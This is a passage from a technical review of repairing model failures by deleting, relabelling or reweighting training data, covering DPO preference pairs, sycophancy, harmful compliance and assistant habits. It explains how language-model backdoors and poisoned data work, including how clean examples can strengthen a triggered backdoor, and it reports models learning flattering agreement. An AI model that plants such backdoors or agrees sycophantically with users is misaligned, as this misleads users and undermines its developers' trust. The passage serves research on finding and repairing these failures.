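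$$s_i = \cos\big(v,\; a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

A preference pair scores high when its accepted response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the model's new behaviour differs from its old behaviour. The score does not estimate what would happen if the pair were missing, so the only way to find out whether the pair matters is to retrain without it.

Xiao and Aranguri deleted the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO. Harmful responses to 120 separate test prompts fell by 63%. Deleting pairs chosen at random, by a judge or by a gradient-based ranking reduced harmful responses less, although the judge and the gradient-based ranking worked better when the fewest pairs were deleted. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following tests barely changed, but the retrained model refused slightly more harmless requests.

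In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal. The dataset therefore contained examples favoring compliance and examples favoring refusal, and deletion worked by changing the balance between them.

The researchers also tried deleting pairs according to which of 20 language models had written the responses. Removing every pair that involved the four most suspect models cut harmful responses by 84%. If all 20 models contributed equally, this would delete about 37% of the pairs. Each of four ranking methods also picked a different set of four models, so the result is weak evidence that those particular models caused the failure.

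### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same kind of ranking failed on a different behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) objected to models' correct answers to factual questions and measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

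Deleting up to 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce this sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also deleted 25,000 pairs chosen by another method, but this did not reduce it either.

The pairs look harmless. Only 4% contain a conversation with more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. A judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of the accepted responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones, so the pairs show no overt preference for agreement.

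Blank and colleagues traced the behaviour to how OLMo's developers produced the pairs. For about half of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the factual questions. DPO trains a model to become more like the one that wrote the accepted responses and less like the one that wrote the rejected responses, apparently even in traits that no single response displays.

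To test this, the researchers generated new responses with other pairs of models and trained 15 students on them. The log ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Swapping which of the original two models wrote the accepted responses and which wrote the rejected ones reduced sycophancy to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of the signal must come from the contrast between accepted and rejected responses.

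Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models was enough to produce the full level of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues conclude that over 70% of the dataset could be deleted without affecting the behaviour, but this holds only if the remaining pairs come from those two models. Deleting individually ranked pairs did not help, but when the researchers removed the large Qwen source and trained only on the 125,000 pairs with responses from a wider pool of models, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with the full dataset.

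Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) examined the same preference data, mainly with Llama models. Before training, the method looks at which concepts a model computes when it reads the pairs, and predicts which behaviours DPO will strengthen. It found several habits that the dataset's creators presumably did not intend:

- complying with harmful requests when the user presents them as fiction
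- inventing web links, especially on sensitive topics
- praising nonsensical ideas about physics
- writing enthusiastic stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish

Changing the data or the training process restored refusals while keeping most of the gains in general performance. Similar changes only partly reduced the invented links and the praise for bad physics. Because the interventions include changes to training as well as data, they do not show how much deletion alone would achieve.

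### Assistant habits that survived deletion

In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a mid-trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the real supervised fine-tuning set. To save computation, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, liberal-leaning answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

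The researchers used the same families of methods that had worked on the bad financial advice. For each behaviour, they deleted the top 10% of documents and, in a second round, the top 25%. Refusal fell clearly more than under random deletion, but most of the other behaviours did not.

Deleting 2,500 documents left the model saying "your feelings are valid" as often as before. This is particularly surprising because only about 50 documents, fewer than 0.2% of the total, contain both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The judge's list may have missed some of those 50, because the judge was told to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging. A simpler test would be to find the 50 documents with a text search, delete them and retrain.

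After one deletion based on the probe, the model referred to ethical frameworks much less often, but it also resembled the mid-trained model on every other behaviour. This suggests that the training run had failed to produce an assistant. If only references to ethical frameworks had been measured, the deletion would have looked like a precise repair.

In another test, Rosser and Lee deleted more and more training examples, using the judge's ranking for the both-sides habit. The habit weakened as they deleted more, but deleting examples at random weakened it just as much.

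The experiment used a weak model. Only 49% of its responses counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3. Each behaviour also had only 100 test questions, so an improvement of a few points would have been hard to detect. The results are good evidence against large effects from these deletions, but not against small ones.

### Were the habits already there?

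Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals in many documents. Alternatively, the model may have learned them earlier as part of an assistant persona, a cluster of related traits, and fine-tuning may only bring that persona out. Rosser and Lee favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours.

The researchers' best evidence comes from fine-tuning the model on coding problems alone. Coding problems rarely discuss politics, but the model still began to give liberal-leaning answers and to present both sides. Every habit except refusal appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture. Adding the documents with the highest refusal scores to the coding data restored refusal.

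The model may also have had the habits before fine-tuning but rarely shown them, because it often failed to answer as an assistant at all. Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," and separately looked at only its usable answers. With either method, its measured behavior was closer to the fine-tuned model's. The difference disappeared for some habits, but some difference remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal.

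Deleting a document from OLMo 3's fine-tuning set may leave similar material in its mid-training data. That data included 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning, some of which came from a collection that the developers reused for fine-tuning.

Rosser and Lee repeated two of the deletion tests on a model that had gone through pretraining but not mid-training. Deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Training on coding data alone also reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. Both results fit the idea that mid-training had supplied part of that behaviour. Deletion was still less effective than they had expected.

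Puzzlingly, removing every bold marker from the training documents did not reduce how often the model used bold. One reader tried a quick replication, in which removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce it. The reader's starting model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader cautioned that the replication might differ in subtle ways, so the bold result is unsettled.

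### Filtering before pretraining

Another objection is that the title of Rosser and Lee's post is too broad. Their experiments used a small fine-tuning run, but many developers use "data filtering" to mean removing documents before pretraining. Filtering at that stage has worked well to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used a classifier to remove harmful information from pretraining data, then trained new models from scratch. The filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the harmful material without reducing their other abilities. O'Brien describes a similar experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained on data filtered to remove information relevant to biological threats scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge, with no notable loss of general ability.

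*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. This suppressed the unwanted knowledge as well as document filtering did and harmed wanted abilities less. The effect grew with the amount of pretraining. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient in the unwanted domain.

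These experiments select documents or tokens by content, before any model has failed, so they do not test influence rankings. They also target knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory procedure, which a model can hardly learn from text that never mentions it. But a model can pick up a tone or a political leaning from text on almost any subject. Because the knowledge is removed before pretraining, the model cannot have learned it at an earlier stage.

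The training stage that produces a behaviour may differ between behaviours and models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. Deleting data from a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, would probably not remove properties that come from those two stages.

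### Does deletion need a narrow source?

The results suggest the hypothesis that deletion works when a behaviour comes from a narrow source and fails when many examples or an earlier training stage support it. The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Behaviour | Stage | Deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Planted backdoor | Fine-tuning | 500 of 5,000 examples | Almost eliminated; random deletion had no effect |
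| Rosser and Lee | Misalignment from half of the data | Fine-tuning | 6,000 of 12,000 documents | Eliminated by the best ranking; random deletion helped a little |
| Paulo and colleagues | Misalignment from all of the data | Fine-tuning | 1,180 of 5,900 examples | Fell from 45% to 40%; random deletion had almost no effect |
| Xiao and Aranguri | Harmful compliance | DPO | 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | Fell by 63%, more than with random deletion |
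| Blank and colleagues | Sycophantic agreement | DPO | Up to 60,000 of 260,000 pairs | No reduction |
| Rosser and Lee | Refusal | Fine-tuning | 2,500 or 6,250 of 25,000 documents | Fell more than with random deletion |
| Rosser and Lee | Most other assistant habits | Fine-tuning | 2,500 or 6,250 of 25,000 documents | About the same as random deletion |

Most of these studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. The most useful evidence comes from within Rosser and Lee's experiment, which used the same model, data and ranking methods for refusal and the other habits. Xiao and Aranguri's work is also fairly comparable with that of Blank and colleagues, because both applied the same kind of probe to DPO data, though for different versions of OLMo.

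The hypothesis is circular if researchers call a source "narrow" only because deletion worked. They need to measure narrowness separately, and these studies contain three ways to do so.

One way to test whether deletion is likely to help is to train on a small random sample of the data. If the behaviour returns at full strength, as it did with 5% of the bad career advice, the data are highly redundant and deleting a few examples will not help. Another is to train on data that should not contain the source of the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. A third is to prompt the model from the previous training stage to act as an assistant and check whether it already shows the behaviour.

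The results so far fit the hypothesis. Deletion reduced refusal, which passes the last two of these tests, but did not remove the both-sides habit, which fails the coding test. Sycophancy fails the sampling test, at least within the pairs from the two Qwen models.

Deletion failed for validating feelings, even though the behaviour was rare in the documents, weaker after training on code, and not fully present before fine-tuning. Either the rankings missed the documents that taught it, or documents without the validating phrase taught the same habit. Goodfire also could not fully remove praise for bad physics, although it appears only in response to a narrow kind of prompt. Evidently, a model can learn such a narrowly triggered behaviour from a broad range of training examples.

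The share of the data that causes a failure is also a poor guide to whether deletion will repair it. The financial advice made up half of its dataset, and the judge removed its effect by finding almost all of it. The backdoor came from only 10% of the data, but deleting half of the poisoned examples did not reliably remove it. Success seems to depend on whether engineers can find and delete most of the examples that could teach the behaviour, and whether an earlier training stage would produce it anyway.

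### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

Even this version of the hypothesis assumes that the failure comes only from bad examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples. In one experiment, the training data are lists of numbers, and the backdoor makes the model answer in German when a trigger appears. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answers in German. Adding clean lists makes the backdoor appear, and adding more makes it stronger.

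For a training set of fixed size, the effect is strongest when the data mix clean and poisoned examples, and it almost disappears when all the examples are clean or all are poisoned. Clean examples strengthen the backdoor most when they closely match the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the trait. Unrelated instruction data weaken the effect but don't fully remove it.

*Homeopathic Learning* proposes a simple regression model to explain this. The following version, with invented numbers, shows the idea. Let the strength of the trait be

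$$y = 3a\,s + b\,t$$

where $s$ is 1 if the task is a number list and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The factor of 3 makes the task a more prominent feature than the trigger. Training chooses $a$ and $b$.

Every poisoned example has $s = 1$, $t = 1$ and $y = 1$, so any solution with $3a + b = 1$ fits. Regularisation favours the solution with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$, which is $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. Most of the predicted trait strength therefore comes from the task. If the trigger appears in a different task, the predicted strength is only 0.1.

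A clean example has $s = 1$, $t = 0$ and $y = 0$. Fitting both kinds of example requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The clean examples rule out the task as an explanation and leave only the trigger, so the trigger now produces the trait at full strength in any task.

If the query is a triggered prompt from another task, an accurate estimate of group influence would mark the clean lists as harmful, because deleting all of them reduces the backdoor's strength from 1 to 0.1. But the same deletion returns $a$ to 0.3, so it would fix the failures in the query and create new ones on number lists without the trigger, where the trait would appear at a strength of 0.9.

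Deleting only some of the poisoned lists could also strengthen the backdoor. If most of the lists are poisoned, removing a few raises the share of clean lists and could bring the mixture closer to the point where the backdoor is strongest. An engineer who saw the behaviour get worse might conclude that the deleted lists had been harmless, although deleting the rest of the poisoned lists would remove the backdoor.

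## Deletion compared with relabelling, reweighting and training on the failures

Instead of deleting training examples, engineers who have collected a set of failures can train the model on those failures directly, correct the labels of the harmful examples, change how much each example counts in training, or add more data of the kind that fails. Few researchers have tried deletion and another repair on the same failures. Tanno and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons.

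### Training on the failures

The researchers tested two repairs on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with flipped training labels. In the first, they fine-tuned the network on the data left after deletion. In the second, they fine-tuned it on the query failures with their correct labels and added a penalty for moving the parameters far from their original values.

Training on the failures fixed more of the held-out failures than deletion did. But even with the penalty, it left accuracy on the remaining set lower than deletion did, by 6% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10.

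The MNIST network was right on about 92% of test images, so a 6-point loss on the remaining set lowers overall accuracy by 5.5 points. To offset that loss, training on the failures would have to correct a share of the failure set 69 percentage points larger than deletion does. On CIFAR-10, a 21-point loss would outweigh even a perfect repair if the original network was right on more than 83% of test images.

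Training on the query failures alone gives the network no images that it already classified correctly. If many of the failures are 1s misclassified as 7s, the network can lower its loss by predicting "1" more often, including for real 7s. Qi and Wang saw similar damage when they trained a model on the negation questions it had failed.

Combining deletion with training on the failures gave the best trade-off. This may be because training on the failures teaches the network the right answers, while the ordinary training data keeps it from forgetting everything else. Tanno and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they do not report a control that trains on the failures together with the full training set, wrong labels included. Without it, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from deleting harmful examples and how much from mixing in ordinary ones.

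### Deleting without retraining

Tanno and colleagues also tested two kinds of approximate deletion, the Newton update and their method based on elastic weight consolidation. They used the flipped-label networks and deleted the top-ranked 15% of the training data (about 450 digits or 7,500 photographs). The second method maximises

$$-\log p(C \mid \theta) - \frac{n}{2}\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} G\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

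where $C$ is the deleted set. The first term grows as the network gets worse at predicting the deleted labels, and the second is the same penalty that their ranking method uses.

On MNIST, the second method gave a considerably better trade-off than the Newton update and came much closer to the results of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy was 5% higher than the Newton update's on the failures but less than 1% lower on the remaining set. The loss on the remaining set could still outweigh the gain in overall accuracy. For a network that is 90% accurate, gaining 5 points on the failures adds 0.5 points to overall accuracy, while losing 1 point on the remaining set subtracts 0.9.

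The first term has no upper limit, so only the penalty stops the network from fitting the deleted labels worse and worse. This does little harm if those labels are false. But a long deletion list also contains correctly labelled examples, and for those the method trains the network towards wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the reduced data leaves those examples out instead.

### Why a corrected label can do more than a deletion

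Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Deleting the photograph stops the model from learning the wrong answer from it. Correcting the label does the same and also gives the model another example of a cat.

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, calculate the difference. In a two-class problem, let $p$ be the probability that the trained model gives to an example's current label. The influence formula then predicts that

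$$\text{effect of relabelling} = \frac{\text{effect of deleting}}{1-p}$$

The current label pushes the model's output with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. This push is small if the model has already learned the label. Deletion removes the push, and relabelling also adds a push of strength $p$ in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. Relabelling therefore has twice the effect of deletion at $p = 0.5$ and ten times the effect at $p = 0.9$.

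From this, Kong and colleagues prove that relabelling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than deleting them. The proof assumes that the influence estimates are accurate and that the effects of individual examples can be summed. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for relabelling, because it changes the training data more than deletion does. The predicted advantage is largest when $p$ is close to 1, which is also where the formula extrapolates furthest.

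With more than two classes, relabelling requires choosing a new label. Kong and colleagues set the target for the current class to zero and give the other classes fractional targets, with larger fractions for classes to which the model assigns higher probability. They do not try to identify the true class, so the photograph labelled "dog" becomes, in effect, an example of "not a dog". A person who recognises the cat could provide more information by labelling it "cat".

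A review by the AI institute appliedAI describes results on four datasets with increasing amounts of label noise. Relabelling did better than deleting every example with a harmful score, and it still worked well when the noise was very high. This makes sense because deletion discards data. If 40% of the labels are wrong, deleting exactly those examples removes 40% of the training set, while correcting their labels keeps all of it.

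These rankings used a small, clean validation set that represented the test data. A ranking based only on failures is riskier to use for relabelling. Deleting a correctly labelled example loses one good example, but relabelling it creates a bad one. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, 46% of the 4,500 images selected by one common ranking had correct labels, so automatically relabelling them all would have created about 2,000 new errors.

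Relabelling should have a particular advantage over deletion against backdoors such as Goel and colleagues' white pixels, which kept working until most of the altered images were deleted. An altered image with its correct label contradicts the link between the white pixels and the wrong label. If engineers found and corrected only half of the 500 altered images, the training set would contain 250 images with white pixels and the right label. The pixels would then predict the wrong label much less reliably, so correcting half of the images might remove the backdoor even though deleting half does not.

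### Swapping preference labels

Preference data is simple to relabel because each pair has only two responses to order. In Goodfire's study of harmful compliance in OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri took the 30,000 pairs that their ranking linked most closely to the behaviour. They deleted these pairs for one training run and swapped each pair's accepted and rejected responses for another.

| Repair | Reduction in harmful responses | Mathematics score | Refusal of harmless requests |
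|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable change | Slightly higher |
| Swap 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

Deletion left 37% of the harmful responses and swapping left 22%, so swapping removed about 40% of what deletion had left.

Xiao and Aranguri say that many of the top-ranked pairs, which favour compliance over refusal, look mislabelled. In the automated labelling process, GPT-4o scored several models' responses to each prompt. The best-scoring response became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one. But in a list of 30,000 pairs, some accepted responses were probably better than the rejected ones. Swapping the labels on those pairs would teach the model to prefer worse answers, which could explain why the mathematics score fell further as the researchers swapped more pairs.

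Swapping the responses within pairs can also work when deleting individual pairs does nothing. This was the case for the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied. The sycophancy came from a consistent difference between two models' responses, so swapping the responses reversed the effect of that difference.

### Changing the weights of examples

Deleting an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero in training. Reweighting can also lower an example's weight partway or raise it, so it should be able to do at least as well as deletion. In practice, though, reweighting examples may have little effect on a large neural network.

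Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, tried reweighting on the CelebA age task, with the same four-to-one imbalance as in the D3M experiment. They trained a simple classifier to predict the network's mistakes and doubled the weight of the training photographs it flagged. They also tried doubling the weight of every photograph in the two smaller groups (young men and old women), which they identified from the dataset's own annotations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

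| Group | Ordinary training | Flagged photographs doubled | Smaller groups doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Old women | 54.2 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Young women | 91.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Old men | 90.4 | 90.1 | 87.2 |
| Overall | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.7 |

The gains were only two or three points. On a very similar version of the task, D3M, the deletion method of Jain and colleagues, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. The difference may be partly because doubling corrects only half of a four-to-one imbalance. Another likely reason is that the network had almost no training error. Doubling a loss close to zero still gives almost zero, so it changes the network little, whereas deleting an example means the network no longer has to fit it.

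Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, avoid this problem by reweighting only the training of the last layer. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on most of the training set, for example 90%, and then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Retrain the last layer on the other 10%, which the network has not seen, with equal weights and a penalty on large parameters.
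3. Estimate each example's influence on the loss of each group in a small set with group labels.
4. Lower the weights of harmful examples and raise those of helpful ones, giving priority to groups with high losses. Then retrain the last layer and repeat.

With the penalty, the loss for the last layer has a single minimum, so the influence formula gives the exact effect of a tiny change in weight. Removing the formula's curvature term, the inverse Hessian, lowered average worst-group accuracy over four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%.

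Deletion experiments also used three of those datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after each repair. Pruning here means Mulchandani and Kim's method of deleting the hardest examples that contain the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Deletion (D3M) | Deletion (pruning) | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9 → 87.2 | 74.8 → 90.9 | 74.9 → 92.9 |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9 → 90.0 | not reported | 46.9 → 87.0 |
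| MultiNLI | 67.2 → 76.0 | 65.9 → 75.9 | 65.9 → 78.5 |

The fairest comparison is between pruning and reweighting, because their starting accuracies are almost identical. Reweighting's final accuracy was 2.0 points higher on Waterbirds and 2.6 points higher on MultiNLI, but D3M's was 3 points higher than reweighting's on CelebA-Blond. The experiments differ in training details and in how they use group labels, so differences this small do not show that either approach is better. Like deletion, reweighting did harm elsewhere, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that mean accuracy fell.

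Their method also in effect deleted mislabelled examples. When the researchers mislabelled up to 40% of the examples used for the last layer, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, almost all the mislabelled examples from the small groups received weights near zero, while many correctly labelled ones from the same groups received high weights. Giving every member of a group the same weight would not separate the mislabelled examples from the correctly labelled ones.

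### Reweighting to help some classes without harming others

Nahin and colleagues use influence vectors, which have one score per class, to look for weights that help chosen classes without hurting the rest. They choose the weights by linear programming, which maximises the predicted benefit to the chosen classes while keeping the predicted result for every class at or above a minimum. A search procedure tries different minimums, trains for one epoch with each resulting set of weights, and keeps the weights that work best.

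They tested this on 55,000 ImageNet photographs in 11 broad classes. The table shows accuracy on the four target classes and on the three other classes that lost the most accuracy. "Ordinary" means one more epoch of training from the same starting point with equal weights.

| Class | Before | After ordinary epoch | After reweighted epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (target) | 12.9 | 17.0 | 18.6 |
| 8 (target) | 31.0 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
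| 9 (target) | 32.1 | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| 10 (target) | 26.7 | 32.7 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 41.5 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 48.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 40.1 | 39.7 | 42.1 |

The target classes gained 0.4 to 13.7 points, but the three other classes lost 4.7 to 6.5, so the result was not a Pareto improvement.

The ordinary epoch changed a class's accuracy by an average of 6 points, up or down, without any reweighting, which makes both the gains and the losses from reweighting harder to interpret. Compared with the ordinary epoch, accuracy with reweighting was only 1.4 to 7.7 points higher on the targets. It was also higher on class 2, but 13.3 points lower on class 4. Repeated runs would be needed to separate the effect of the weights from this variation.

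On CIFAR-10, Nahin and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that gives more weight to every example in a target class. Compared with an ordinary training epoch, their method raised accuracy on the two target classes by 1.2 and 0.4 points, while the simpler one raised the first by 0.2 and lowered the second by 0.3. Their method also caused the largest loss in any non-target class, 2.1 points. With 1,000 test images per class, none of these differences is strong evidence of a real effect.

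Whether reweighting lowers accuracy can also depend on the fairness goal. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, report that on several tables of personal data their weights improved equal opportunity without lowering accuracy. Equal opportunity means that people who should get a positive prediction are equally likely to get one, whichever group they belong to. A model can get closer to this goal by fixing errors in the group it serves worse. Sattigeri and colleagues lost some accuracy when they narrowed the demographic parity gap, which does not depend on whether predictions are correct.

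### Adding data of the kind that fails

Deletion and reweighting can only use examples already in the training set. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues tested adding new ones. They used CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes with five kinds of object in each. They removed most of the training images of one kind from each class, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. They then added 100 images per class from a separate pool and retrained the network.

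| Images added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Chosen at random | 71.2% |
| Those the network was least confident about | 71.6% |
| Those most like the network's past mistakes | 72.0% |

Adding random images alone produced two-thirds of the best result's 2.4-point gain. Choosing images similar to past mistakes mattered more for the rare kinds, where it improved accuracy more than either alternative did. Unlike most repairs that target a weak group, this one also raised overall accuracy.

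If no pool of real images exists, engineers can generate images. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers found descriptions of the images that a network tended to get wrong, such as white cats on grass. They generated 100 images per class from these descriptions and retrained the last layer. This improved accuracy on similar real images more than generic synthetic images did, but it lowered overall accuracy from 79.1% to 77.8%. Generic synthetic images also lowered it, to 78.4%, so about half of the loss probably came from using synthetic images of any kind.

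### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause of the failures | Suitable repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that people can correct | Relabelling | Correctly labelled examples get wrong labels |
| Wrong labels with no clear right answer | Deletion | The list also includes rare, correct examples |
| Correctly labelled examples that mislead the model | Deletion or a lower weight | Accuracy falls on inputs those examples helped |
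| Large groups that teach a shortcut | Deletion, or reweighting the last layer | Accuracy falls in the larger groups |
| Too few examples of one kind | Adding real examples, or training on the failures mixed with ordinary data | Added data may not resemble real use |
| A consistent difference between accepted and rejected responses | Reversing or replacing the pairs | The model also learns unwanted preferences |

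None of these repairs works if the input lacks the information needed to answer, or if the model is too simple for the task. If a behaviour comes from an earlier stage of training, deleting later examples may change little, as with most of the assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied. Adding new examples of the desired behaviour is more promising in that case, because they can counteract what the model has already learned.

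Engineers rarely know the cause of a failure in advance, but inspecting a sample of the most influential training examples can help identify it. They can correct wrong labels, delete examples that have no clear answer, and keep rare examples that are labelled correctly. If most of the sample looks sound, the cause is more likely to be missing data or an imbalance between groups.
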